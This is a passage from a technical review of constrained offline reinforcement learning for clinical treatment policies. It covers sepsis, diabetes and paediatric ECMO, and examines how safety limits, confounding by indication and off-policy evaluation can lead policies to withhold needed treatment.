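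The method works backwards through the stages, solving a single-decision problem at each one. It first finds the best rule for the last stage, subject to that stage's limit. It then moves to the stage before and counts both the immediate benefit and the benefit the later rule will bring.

Working backwards is valid only if the risk at a stage depends on the treatment given at that stage and not on earlier treatments. This is a reasonable approximation for low blood sugar, which insulin causes within hours or days, although repeated episodes can weaken a patient's warning symptoms. If the assumption fails, the true risk may be above the limit, or it may be below the limit and some patients may needlessly go without useful treatment.

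Liu and colleagues also define two figures that a developer could estimate before training: the lowest risk any policy can achieve at a stage, and the risk of the policy that maximises benefit and ignores harm. In the invented population these are 0 and 50 bleeds. A limit above the higher figure has no effect, and a limit just above the lower figure allows very little treatment.

Their training method slightly overestimates risk by design. A yes-or-no count of risk is hard to optimise, so they use a smoother count that includes part of the risk of treatments the rule narrowly rejects. They prove that this makes no difference with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the rule, but in a small study it could leave some of the allowed risk unused.

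The error in value (benefit) also shrinks more slowly than the error in risk (harm) as the number of patients grows. According to the paper's error bounds, halving the error in value takes about eight times as many patients, compared with about four times as many for risk. Liu and colleagues note that studies of this kind usually have only a few hundred patients.

Separate limits for each stage can do less good than one overall limit when treatment helps more at some stages than at others. Suppose the invented hospital decides on treatment at two visits, and the drug prevents one death for every bleed it causes at the first visit and three at the second. With a limit of 10 bleeds per visit, the hospital can prevent 40 deaths. With a limit of 20 over both visits, it can prevent 60 by saving the whole allowance for the second visit, if enough patients need treatment then, but nobody gets the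 drug at the first visit.

A limit on the whole course of treatment normally applies to the average across patients, so it doesn't stop treatment for any particular patient. If a developer programs it as a separate limit for each patient, someone who needed a lot of treatment early could be refused more after deteriorating later.

Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, add up each kind of burden over two stages. Where no clinical threshold exists, they set the limit by default at 85% of the average burden in the records. The effect of this 15% cut depends on how well clinicians were already choosing patients:

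| Current care in the invented hospital | Bleeds now | New limit | Fewer deaths prevented under the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the high-risk group | 10 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Treats everyone | 50 | 42.5 | 0.75 |

In the first row, every treated patient has a high risk of dying, so the hospital can reduce bleeding only by withholding the drug from people who need it. In the second row, the hospital can stop treating 150 low-risk patients, who gain little from the drug. A default based on current care is therefore most restrictive for hospitals that already treat the right patients. It makes more sense for burdens that good treatment reduces. For sepsis, Lei and Qu suggest counting low blood pressure and persistently high lactate as burdens.

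Lei and Qu also replace the average outcome with a chosen quantile. A low quantile protects patients who respond badly, while a high one favours strong recoveries. They report better trade-offs between benefit and risk than earlier quantile methods, which ignore harm. But a quantile can remove the reason to treat if the outcome measure is too crude. In the invented population, 86% of patients survive untreated, so the median outcome is survival whether the hospital treats everyone or no one. A finer measure, such as an organ-failure score, avoids this problem.

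### Safety limits and limits on straying from the records

A policy trained on records needs another restriction, which is easily confused with a safety limit. If clinicians almost never gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the records contain little to correct an overly optimistic estimate of its effect. Developers therefore keep the policy close to treatments that appear often in the records. This reduces the risk of bad estimates but does not replace a safety limit, because a policy that copies clinicians can exceed the limit if they did.

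Some methods use both kinds of restriction, including Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning, the sepsis method of Yan and colleagues. Another, from *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026), uses implicit Q-learning to train sepsis policies on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Implicit Q-learning imitates recorded decisions but gives more weight to those with better estimated results, so it has no examples from which to learn a treatment that clinicians never gave.

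Liang and colleagues then added a Lagrangian penalty to limit violations of sepsis guidelines to 10% of decisions. Their two examples of a violation are giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid and continuing aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. A policy that never gave high-dose vasopressors or aggressive fluids would avoid both.

| Policy | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
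|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Learned, no penalty | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Learned, with penalty | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The penalty brought violations below the clinicians' rate and lowered the estimated value only slightly. With survival worth 1 and death worth −1, the drop of 0.017 corresponds to roughly one more death per 100 patients. However, the estimates are too rough for such a small difference to mean much. The clinicians' estimated value is 0.528, but the 13.2% mortality in these records implies about 0.6.

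The constrained policy also left almost half of its 10% violation allowance unused. The policy without a penalty exceeded 10%, so an exact solution to the constrained problem would have used the full allowance. Even randomly assigning 60% of patients to the unpenalised policy and the rest to the constrained one would give 10% violations and an estimated value of 0.672. Fewer violations may still be preferable if they reflect better-timed treatment. But the comparison doesn't include treatment rates, so it is unclear whether the penalty improved the timing or only made the policy give less fluid and fewer vasopressors.

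*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens as the limit on straying gets tighter. The study used hourly records from 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of life support that takes over some of the work of the heart and lungs. Clinicians adjust the machine as the child's condition changes. For each of four oxygen and blood-flow settings, the policy could recommend an increase, a decrease or no change.

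The study sorted the children's hourly states into 100 clusters and counted how often each action occurred in each cluster. The policy could favour an action only if its count reached a threshold. For rarer actions, the policy kept the same probabilities as the clinicians.

| Policy | Disagreement with clinicians | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on straying | 68% | −0.18 |
| Threshold of 5 | 20% | −3.04 |
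| Threshold of 10 | 11% | −3.56 |
| Threshold of 15 | 9% | −3.56 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 6% | −4.32 |

Higher thresholds brought the policy closer to the clinicians, but this doesn't mean it was suitably active, because clinicians left the settings alone in most hours. If, hypothetically, they changed a particular setting in 8% of hours, a policy that never changed it would disagree with them only 8% of the time. That policy would miss every adjustment, yet look closer to clinical practice than the policy with a threshold of 15.

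The thresholds probably push the policy toward leaving settings unchanged. The children had about 80 hours of records each, and training used two-thirds of the children, which gives around 42 hours per cluster. An action has to occur in over a third of those hours to reach a threshold of 15. If clinicians rarely change a setting, "no change" may be the only action that qualifies.

When the policy is inactive, the child stays on life support with the same settings. The danger is that the policy won't adjust the machine when the child's condition changes. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues themselves warn that agreement with clinicians doesn't establish benefit or safety.

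### When treatment appears to cause death

Even with perfectly tuned training, a policy will withhold treatment if the data make treatment look harmful. Suppose the invented hospital's records don't show which patients were high-risk, and its clinicians gave the drug to 90% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients.

| Patients | Treated: deaths | Untreated: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 45 of 180 (25%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
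| Low-risk | 1.25 of 50 (2.5%) | 13.5 of 450 (3%) |
| Both together | 46.25 of 230 (20%) | 21.5 of 470 (5%) |

The drug lowers mortality in each group, but in the combined records treated patients die about four times as often as untreated ones. A policy trained on those records would withhold the drug from all 700 patients, whatever the safety limit. This is confounding by indication, which occurs because clinicians treat sicker patients more and sicker patients die more often.

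*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) is an early demonstration of the problem in reinforcement learning. Its data covered 21,189 intensive-care stays, and its policy chose among 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Like many early sepsis policies, the policy sorted patients into a fixed number of states and gave everyone in a state the same recommendation. When a state included patients with and without septic shock, those without it had received less treatment and survived more often, so training favoured less treatment for everyone in that state.

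The correction changes how patients are sorted into states by giving more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment, severity and death, and by including the previous 12 hours of treatment. Patients with and without shock then fell into the same state less often, and those who still shared a state had received more similar vasopressor doses. If clinicians treat two groups within one state very differently, they probably know something about the patients that the state leaves out. Developers can test their own states by looking for such differences.

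The correction left some states mixed, and the published results compare the states before and after it, not the doses that the resulting policies recommend. Even with the corrected states, the estimated value of a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid was not significantly different from that of the clinicians' policy. Sepsis patients would be unlikely to do equally well with almost no treatment. Liu and colleagues point out that clinicians may have information about their patients that the model lacks, in which case the estimated value of their decisions is too low.

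They also mention a simpler source of error. If a treatment is missing from the records, the patient appears to have received less than they did, and any recovery counts in favour of the lower dose.

In later work, Liang and colleagues try to recognise sicker patients by other signs. They use clinical notes, along with how often staff take measurements and write notes, because both become more frequent as patients deteriorate. In one example, a nursing note about worsening circulation led the policy to recommend more vasopressor. Adding text to the structured measurements raised the policy's estimated value from 0.574 to 0.679. This suggests that notes contain useful information about severity, but no estimate from the same records can show that the confounding is gone. They acknowledge that bedside assessments and conversations may never be recorded.

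### What to fix, and in what order

The first step is to check the estimates, because every later step depends on them. To check the estimate of bleeding risk, a developer can group patients who received the drug by their predicted risk and count how many in each group bled. If the predicted risk was 10% but only 5% bled, that would explain a policy that treats half as many people as the limit allows. The benefit estimate is harder to check, but the developer can at least look for states that group together patients whom clinicians could tell apart and treated differently.

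The next step is to add a minimum-benefit requirement, so that training can't settle on withholding treatment from everyone. With B(π) as the policy's benefit over treating no one and b as the minimum, the objective becomes

V(π) − λ · (C(π) − d) + μ · (B(π) − b),

where the second multiplier, μ, rises whenever benefit is too low. B(π) is the value minus a constant, so raising μ has the same effect as reducing the weight on harm from λ to λ/(1 + μ). Suppose the invented hospital fixes λ at 4, which would leave everyone untreated, but requires at least 20 prevented deaths. Then μ rises until it passes one-third, the weight on harm drops below 3, and the high-risk group qualifies for treatment.

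The requirement can't correct a confounded estimate. In the mixed records above, the drug appears to kill patients, so any policy that gives it to those patients would appear to have no benefit. Training would then fail to meet the requirement, which would at least alert the developer to a problem that might otherwise be mistaken for caution.

Training should also start from usual care. The developer first trains the policy to imitate clinicians and then improves it in small steps. If training stops early, the policy is still close to existing care, whereas a policy that started from no treatment may still treat almost nobody. But the policy also starts with the clinicians' mistakes, including any failure to treat.

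Finally, the developer should save policies from many rounds and weights and compare them on data not used in training. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues' selection rule, which uses confidence bounds on both harm and value, is a good basis, but it should also require a minimum benefit and fall back on usual care instead of never treating. The badly tuned run described earlier, with its large step size, produced one policy that treated everyone, one that treated nobody and one that treated the high-risk group. Only the third meets both a limit of 20 bleeds and a minimum of 20 prevented deaths.

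## Measuring how often, and in whom, the policy treats

A policy can have a good estimated benefit after training and still treat too few patients, because the estimate may be wrong. The policy's recommendations are easier to check than the estimate, because a developer can run the policy on the records of patients left out of training and count how many it would treat, at what doses, how soon and for how long.

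Each figure should appear beside the same figure for the behaviour policy, the treatment pattern of the clinicians in the records. Without this comparison, the fall in vasopressor use that Jia and colleagues reported, for example, could be mistaken for excessive withholding, although clinicians gave the drug even less often.

### What to count

| Measure | How to report it | Problem it can expose |
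|---|---|---|
| Treatment rate | Share of patients treated, and share of decisions to treat | Widespread withholding |
| Dose distribution | Share of decisions at zero, low, medium and high doses | Doses too small to work |
| Time to first treatment | Share of patients treated within, say, 4, 12 and 24 hours of first needing it | Delay |
| Stopping | Share of treatments stopped, why, and how many restart within a day | Stopping too early |

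The two treatment rates can differ widely. If a policy gives every patient one dose and then stops, it treats 100% of patients but chooses treatment in very few of its decisions. Average doses can also mislead, since giving half the patients nothing and the other half a double dose has the same average as giving everyone the usual dose.

Measures of time to first treatment should account for patients who are never treated. Suppose one policy treats 100 patients in shock after six hours, while another treats 40 of them after two hours and never treats the rest. Averaging over only the treated patients makes the second policy look better. Reporting the share of all patients treated by each hour avoids this error.

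Records can also hide a policy's delay in treating. Suppose clinicians start a vasopressor at hour 4 and the patient's blood pressure recovers. A policy that would have waited is then applied to the recovered patient's data at hour 8 and recommends nothing, so the delay never shows up as a missed treatment. The fairest time to compare the policy with clinicians is when a patient first needs treatment, before the clinicians' response changes their condition.

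Stopping is harder to interpret than starting because clinicians stop treatment both when a patient has recovered and when a dying patient has moved to comfort care. The record may show only that the dose fell to zero. For some policies, stopping is the main decision. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, for instance, is about taking patients off machines that support the circulation.

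Evaluators should break down all of these measures by severity of illness and by patient characteristics such as age or sex, and report confidence intervals for small groups. If a policy misses two of 20 patients who need treatment, its observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

### Missed and unnecessary treatment

A treatment rate becomes more informative once someone has decided which patients should be treated. The missed-treatment rate, M, is the share of those patients whom the policy leaves untreated. Its counterpart, the unnecessary-treatment rate, is the share of the other patients whom the policy treats. With N(X) again equal to 1 for patients who should be treated and 0 for everyone else, it is

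U = E[ π(X) · (1 − N(X)) ] / E[ 1 − N(X) ].

Suppose that in the invented population of 1,000, the 200 high-risk and 300 middle-risk patients should be treated and the 500 low-risk patients should not.

| Policy | Treatment rate | Missed-treatment rate | Unnecessary-treatment rate | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Treat 200 high-risk patients | 20% | 60% | 0% | 30 |
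| Treat 200 middle-risk patients | 20% | 60% | 0% | 10 |
| Treat 200 low-risk patients | 20% | 100% | 40% | 1 |
| Treat 200 high-risk and 200 middle-risk patients | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 47.5 |

Either rate alone has a trivial winner. Treating everyone gives a perfect missed-treatment rate, and treating no one gives a perfect unnecessary-treatment rate.

If a share p of patients should be treated, the treatment rate is

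T = p · (1 − M) + (1 − p) · U.

Very different combinations of M and U can therefore produce the same T, as in the three policies with a treatment rate of 20%. But if T is lower than p, some patients who need the drug must go untreated. Even if every treated patient needs the drug, the policy treats only T/p of those who need it, so M is at least 1 − T/p. If half the population needs the drug and only 20% receive it, the policy misses at least 60% of the patients who need it.

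The invented hospital's limit of 20 serious bleeds, which allows it to treat 400 people, likewise means missing at least 20%.

The missed-treatment rate counts every missed patient equally, although the consequences of missing them differ. A policy that treats 200 high-risk patients and one that treats 200 middle-risk patients both miss 60%, but the first prevents three times as many deaths. Reporting the rate separately for each risk group shows the difference.

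### Who should have been treated?

The missed-treatment rate depends heavily on the standard. Here is what happens to the policy of treating only the invented high-risk group:

| Standard for "should be treated" | Patients who meet it | Missed-treatment rate |
|---|---|---|
| The drug raises survival by at least 10 percentage points | 200 | 0% |
| Risk of death without the drug is at least 10% | 500 | 60% |
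| The drug brings any expected benefit | 1,000 | 80% |

The criterion in the second row resembles a guideline. Anyone who applies it to a record will get the same answer, so it is a good first choice. But a single threshold ignores much of what a clinician would consider, and a patient who meets it may have refused the drug.

A panel of experts can read the whole record, including the notes. The experts should not know what the policy recommended or how the patient fared, since knowing that a patient died makes the earlier treatment look inadequate. Panels are slow and expensive. Their members also disagree, so a report should state how much.

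Panels can also judge omissions that no written rule covers. In NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark for medical language models, experts rated 4,249 possible management steps for 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had consulted specialists. Advice from the 31 models carried a risk of severe harm in up to about 22% of cases, and omissions made up roughly three-quarters of the harmful errors. A test that looked only for harmful recommendations would have missed most of these errors. The finding matters for treatment policies too, although they choose doses from a fixed list instead of giving written advice.

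Estimated benefit, used in the first and third rows, comes closest to the real question but is the easiest standard to get wrong. The test is circular if the developer uses the same estimates to train and to judge the policy. If a model wrongly finds no benefit in the high-risk group, the policy will leave that group untreated, and by the same estimates nobody there will appear to have needed treatment. At the very least, the estimates used to judge the policy should come from other data, preferably a trial.

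Using two standards and investigating the patients for whom their results differ is often more useful than choosing one. If a patient meets a guideline's criteria for treatment but has an estimated benefit of zero, either the guideline is too broad for that patient or the estimate is confounded.

### Intensifying treatment in diabetes

Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications*, tested policies for type 2 diabetes against a guideline standard. Their records covered 71,863 patients in Singapore. At each visit the policy could leave treatment unchanged, raise or lower doses, or add one of ten types of drug. The goal was to lower HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, to 7%.

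Their appropriate intensification rate is the share of visits with HbA1c above 7% at which the policy raises a dose or adds a drug. It is one minus a missed-treatment rate in which every reading above 7% counts as a need for more treatment.

Nambiar and colleagues compared conservative Q-learning (CQL) with an older training method, DDQN. CQL lowers the estimated value of treatments that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients, whereas DDQN does not. The team also trained CQL on resampled records in which rare treatments appeared more often.

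| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Appropriate intensification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 40.3% |
| CQL | 62.5% | 37.8% |
| CQL, resampled records | 41.3% | 76.1% |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% |

A policy that nobody should use can score well on either measure. Clinicians made no change at 64% of all visits, so a policy that never changed anything would agree with them about 64% of the time, slightly more often than CQL does, but its intensification rate would be zero. A policy that raised the dose at every visit would intensify appropriately 100% of the time, because the measure excludes visits at which HbA1c is already on target.

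DDQN comes close to that second extreme. It was far more likely than CQL to add new drugs, and it more often broke the study's four prescribing rules, such as the rule against starting metformin in patients with severe kidney disease. DDQN's rate is weak evidence of how well it chose patients. The same rate for visits with HbA1c at or below 7% would show whether it treated as often there.

The clinicians' 40.3% is equally hard to judge. They made no change at 51.2% of visits with HbA1c above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that short consultations or a lack of expertise may explain this. But some of those decisions may have been right, because a frail patient at risk of low blood sugar may need a looser target than 7%.

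The prescribing rules also affected how much the policies treated. All four rules forbid a drug in certain patients, and a policy whose preferred drug is forbidden takes the best permitted option, which may be no change. Enforcing the rules lowered the intensification rate of the resampled policy in the table from 76.1% to 68.5%. The rates varied by about as much between the three training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, reporting the rate with and without a constraint is a simple way to look for this effect.

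### Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning

Yan and colleagues presented their sepsis method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how common each combination of patient state and dose is in the records. A "guardian" marks the rarest combinations as off limits.
2. Build a simulator that finds the recorded cases most like the current patient and dose, and uses what happened to them next.
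3. Train a policy in the simulator to keep organ failure low, while limiting low oxygen saturation, low urine output and visits to combinations that are off limits.

CQL discourages unfamiliar doses. The guardian also discourages familiar doses that would lead, a few steps later, to patient states the records hardly cover.

Yan and colleagues adapted the diabetes measure to sepsis. Their Appropriate Intensification Rate is

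number of steps at which the patient needs more treatment and the policy increases it / number of steps at which the patient needs more treatment.

A patient "needs more treatment" when oxygen saturation or urine output is below the minimum set by the method's own safety constraints. Treatment counts as increased based only on the policy's recommendation. No clinician judged whether the increase was appropriate, so nothing outside the study's rules checks the measure.

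| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Appropriate Intensification Rate | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.9% | 13.0% | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | 90.9% | 30.5% | 5.53% |
| CCQL | 82.7% | 3.93% | 4.81% |
| CCQL with guardian | 82.7% | 30.2% | 5.17% |
| Simulator-trained, safety constraints only | Under 0.01% | 49.6% | None available |
| Simulator-trained, safety constraints and guardian | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% |
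| Clinicians | – | Not reported | 6.32% |

Yan and colleagues describe CCQL only as a variant of CQL from Nambiar and colleagues' work, which contains several such variants, so the extra C may not stand for "constrained". The difference between the two rows is therefore not clear evidence that a safety constraint reduced treatment.

Comparing CCQL with CQL shows how loosely these measures are connected. CCQL intensified treatment less than a third as often as CQL, yet it agreed with clinicians more often, and estimated mortality was practically the same. The additional intensification under CQL may have been unnecessary, or the simulator may have been unable to capture the harm of leaving it out.

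The second explanation is plausible. Like the MedGym sepsis simulation, this one doesn't track blood pressure, so it is unlikely to show what happens when a policy withholds vasopressors. The rate is also poorly suited to these treatments. The policy can give only fluid and vasopressors, but a patient with low oxygen usually needs oxygen or help with breathing. Extra fluid can make the lungs worse, so some of the increases that count as appropriate may be harmful.

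The simulator-trained policy without the guardian had the highest rate in the table, intensifying treatment in 49.6% of the steps that called for it, but it was the least usable. It almost never agreed with clinicians, and its average change in vasopressor dose between steps was 50.5, compared with 4.34 for clinicians. Its simulated patients were too unstable for a mortality estimate.

Adding the guardian to that policy brought dose changes back to the clinicians' level and kept the intensification rate at 44.8%. This is the best result in the study, with an estimated mortality of 1.38%. But the policy was trained in the same kind of simulator that produced the estimate, so it could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Adding the guardian to CQL and CCQL raised their intensification rates and, if anything, their estimated mortality.

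Clinicians' intensification rate would have been the most useful comparison, but it is missing. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the policy, at 44.8%, intensifies treatment more or less often than clinicians currently do.

### Doses by severity

A single rate also does not show which patients get the extra treatment. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) compared their policy's doses with clinicians' doses in three bands of the SOFA organ-failure score: up to 5, 6 to 14, and 15 or more. They trained the policy, also called medDreamer, on the records of 21,233 adults with sepsis and on simulated continuations of those records.

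Clinicians mostly gave little fluid and little or no vasopressor, and gave more of both to sicker patients. medDreamer recommended moderate vasopressor doses more often than clinicians gave them, and its vasopressor use also rose with severity. But in the highest SOFA band, it never recommended a higher vasopressor dose than the clinicians had given, so all its increases over their doses were for less severely ill patients.

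This pattern isn't necessarily a fault, since clinicians may already give the sickest patients as much as is useful, and earlier treatment might prevent some patients from becoming that ill. Experts should still examine it, and the overall dose distribution would have hidden it.

medDreamer also gave very little fluid at all severities, which Xu and colleagues present as a new perspective on reducing fluid. It could equally be under-treatment. The policy's estimated mortality of 14.25% can't settle the matter, and it lies outside its own published 95% interval of 14.6% to 17.5%.

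Xu and colleagues support the policy by plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. Except in the highest SOFA band, mortality is lowest where the two doses match and rises as the actual dose moves above or below the recommended one. They regard this V shape as the sign of a good policy.

Confounding by indication is enough to produce half of the same V for a no-treatment policy. In the invented records from the previous section, treated patients died four times as often as untreated ones, although the drug lowered mortality in both risk groups. The no-treatment policy matches what clinicians did for the untreated patients and differs for the treated ones, so mortality is four times as high where clinicians' decisions differed from the policy.

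### Checking individual patients

Averages within a severity band can still hide bad recommendations for particular people. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019), Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the doses that the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy described earlier, would have recommended for individual patients. They questioned whether those recommendations supported the developers' claims. Matthieu Komorowski and the other developers replied the same year with a more detailed account of how the system works.

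Individual cases can reveal a fault, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because a critic can pick the worst recommendation and a developer can pick the best. Festor and colleagues later counted hazardous decisions and found that, by their criteria, the original AI Clinician made slightly fewer than the clinicians did. A poor recommendation for one patient therefore doesn't show that the policy is worse than current care, though it is still a fault even if the policy's total is slightly better.

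A fairer review would draw patients at random from those for whom the policy and the clinicians differ most, and ask experts to choose between the two treatments without knowing which one the policy chose.

### Changing one measurement at a time

Another way to examine individual decisions is to alter a patient's record and see how the recommended dose changes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) calls this a counterfactual clinical audit and applies it to two sepsis policies. MedDT learns to imitate clinicians, using the patient's measurements and earlier doses. HCT-RL combines imitation with reinforcement learning and ignores earlier doses.

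| Change to the record | Response they wanted | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in creatinine, a measure of kidney function | Little change in dose | Average change of 0.060 | Average change of 0.032 |
| Lactate set to 15 levels, from low to very high | More treatment as lactate rises | Fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Rose steadily by about 10% |
| Falling blood pressure, alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | A steeper rise in vasopressor dose when all three worsen | Almost no difference | Steeper rise |

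MedDT had scored better on conventional measures. Its doses were closer to the clinicians', with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742, and its estimated value was slightly higher. Measuring agreement with clinicians therefore did not show that the policy treated less as one sign of danger increased.

When Ren and Liao repeated the blood pressure test on a newer database from the same Boston hospital, MedDT did worse. It recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure than when blood pressure fell alone, while HCT-RL still recommended more.

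The lactate result needs some caution. The study measured fluid and vasopressor doses as one combined quantity, so the fall doesn't show which of them MedDT reduced. The test also raises lactate while leaving blood pressure and everything else unchanged, a combination that may not occur in real patients. The results of the second and third tests come from one training run of each policy, although Ren and Liao trained each policy five times.

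A more basic limitation is that the tests check the direction of a response but not its size. A policy that gave exactly one-hundredth of HCT-RL's doses would pass every test while giving patients almost nothing. Its response to errors in creatinine would be a hundred times smaller, which counts as an improvement. Its doses would still rise by 10% with lactate, and more steeply when all three signs worsened. The no-treatment policy would get a perfect score on the creatinine test, though it would fail the blood pressure test because its dose never rises.

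Audits of this kind can detect a policy that responds in the wrong direction, but they work best alongside the dose distribution, which can reveal doses that are too small to help even when the direction is correct.

### When the records include withdrawal of care

Ren and Liao attribute the fall in MedDT's doses to the records of dying patients. As sepsis worsens, lactate may climb until the patient, family and clinicians decide on comfort care and stop the vasopressor. The record then shows very high lactate followed by a lower dose. A policy that imitates clinicians can learn to lower the dose when lactate is very high, even for a patient who could still recover and wants treatment. The paper's title calls this toxic mimicry.

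The problem could be large, since in a review that Ren and Liao cite, withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment preceded from 0% to 84% of deaths in intensive care, depending on the study. But their data had no labels for goals of care, so they could not test the explanation directly. MedDT might have reduced doses for another reason, such as its reliance on earlier doses. Retraining it without the records that follow a decision to withdraw care would show whether the pattern disappears.

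Withdrawal of treatment distorts the measurement of a policy as well as its training. If an audit counts patients on comfort care as under-treated, a policy can improve its missed-treatment rate by treating them against their wishes.

Xu and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn. This removes the misleading doses, but it also removes many patients for whom treatment had failed, so treatment can look more successful than it was. An alternative is to keep each patient's record up to the decision to withdraw care and exclude only the later steps from the missed-treatment rate. The patient's death should still count when estimating how well the earlier treatment worked.

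Both approaches depend on finding the decision to withdraw treatment, which may appear only in a clinical note. The frequency of these decisions varies between racial, ethnic and socioeconomic groups. Ren and Liao warn that a policy that mistakes withdrawal for good treatment could therefore under-treat some groups more than others. Comparing missed-treatment rates between groups can reveal this if comfort care is equally identifiable in each group's records.

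## Estimating benefit from past records when the policy withholds treatment

Developers use off-policy evaluation to estimate from records alone whether patients would do better under a policy, which can't be determined from how often the policy treats and at what doses. The method works well when clinicians often did what the policy recommends. Policies that withhold treatment from very ill patients are the hardest to evaluate, because clinicians rarely do that and the records contain few examples of what happens next.

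### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

Importance weighting looks only at patients who happened to receive what the policy would have chosen, and counts each of them more heavily the rarer that choice was. With one decision per patient, patient i has the weight

w_i = π(A_i | X_i) / b(A_i | X_i).

Here A_i is the recorded decision, to treat or not, and X_i stands for the patient's characteristics. The top of the fraction is the probability that the policy would make that decision for such a patient, and the bottom is the probability that clinicians would. With Y_i as the outcome, the estimated value is the weighted average

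Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i.

Dividing the weighted sum of outcomes by the total weight, known as normalising, keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes. Dividing by the number of patients instead gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far off.

An outcome model predicts how each patient would do with and without treatment, then averages the predictions that match the policy's choices. For n patients the estimate is

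(1/n) Σ [ π(X_i) · μ̂(1, X_i) + (1 − π(X_i)) · μ̂(0, X_i) ],

where the hats mark predictions of the average outcomes μ(1, X) and μ(0, X).

A doubly robust estimate starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its errors:

outcome-model estimate + (1/n) Σ w_i · ( Y_i − μ̂(A_i, X_i) ).

In large samples it is right if either the outcome model or the model of clinicians' choices is right.

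All three methods assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. They also assume that, for every kind of patient, clinicians sometimes made the same choice as the policy. If clinicians always treated a certain kind of patient, calculating the weight for withholding treatment requires dividing by zero, and the outcome model has to extrapolate from other kinds of patients.

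### Four patients standing in for 200

Suppose the invented hospital wants to estimate mortality under the no-treatment policy, and its clinicians gave the drug to nearly all high-risk patients.

| Risk group | Patients | Left untreated | Weight of each untreated patient | Weight with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| Middle | 300 | 150 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 500 | 400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

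With the full weights, the estimate is correct on average, at 14.0%, but it depends heavily on four untreated high-risk patients. Each death among them counts as 50 in the weighted total, which adds 5 percentage points to estimated mortality. Each patient has a 40% risk of dying, so there is a 13% chance that all four survive and estimated mortality is about 6.0%. There is a 35% chance that exactly one dies, which gives 11.0%, the same as treating the high-risk group. So in nearly half of samples like this one, never treating would look at least as good as treating the high-risk patients, who gain most from treatment.

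Developers often cap large weights so that a few patients can't dominate the result. With a cap of 10, the four high-risk patients count as 40 people instead of 200. No other weight reaches the cap. The expected deaths are 16 + 45 + 15 = 76 in a total weight of 840, so estimated mortality is about 9.0%. The cap has in effect removed 160 high-risk patients from the population, but only for policies that leave them untreated:

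| Policy | True mortality | Estimate with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Treat the high-risk group | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Treat everyone | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| Treat everyone except the high-risk group | 12.25% | 7.0% |

The policy that withholds the drug from exactly the patients who need it most gets the best score. Treating no one wrongly appears better than treating the high-risk group unless all four untreated patients die, which has a probability of under 3%.

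An outcome model uses no weights, but it can also fail on the same records. It is trained on 196 treated high-risk patients and only four untreated ones, so it may predict the treated group's 25% mortality for the untreated patients too. The estimated mortality without treatment would then be 11.0%, as if the drug did nothing for high-risk patients. With uncapped weights, the doubly robust correction would add 30 expected deaths and restore the true 14.0%, but with weights capped at 10 it adds only six, which raises the estimate to 11.6%.

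If clinicians had treated all 200 high-risk patients, the normalised estimate would be 60 deaths among 800 people, or 7.5%. A reader could not tell from that figure alone that it leaves out a fifth of the population.

### Repeated decisions

When clinicians make a series of decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

w_i = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t),

where s_t is the patient's state at step t and a_t is the recorded action. If clinicians withheld a drug half the time at each of 13 steps, only one patient in 8,192 would go untreated throughout. And if the policy always recommends a single action, one departure from it reduces the patient's weight to zero.

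In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how this affects sepsis policies. They divided the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients into four-hour steps, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses at each step. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time training a policy on 80% of them and evaluating it on the rest.

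Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the evaluation relied on short and unusual stays. Even for a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action in each state, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

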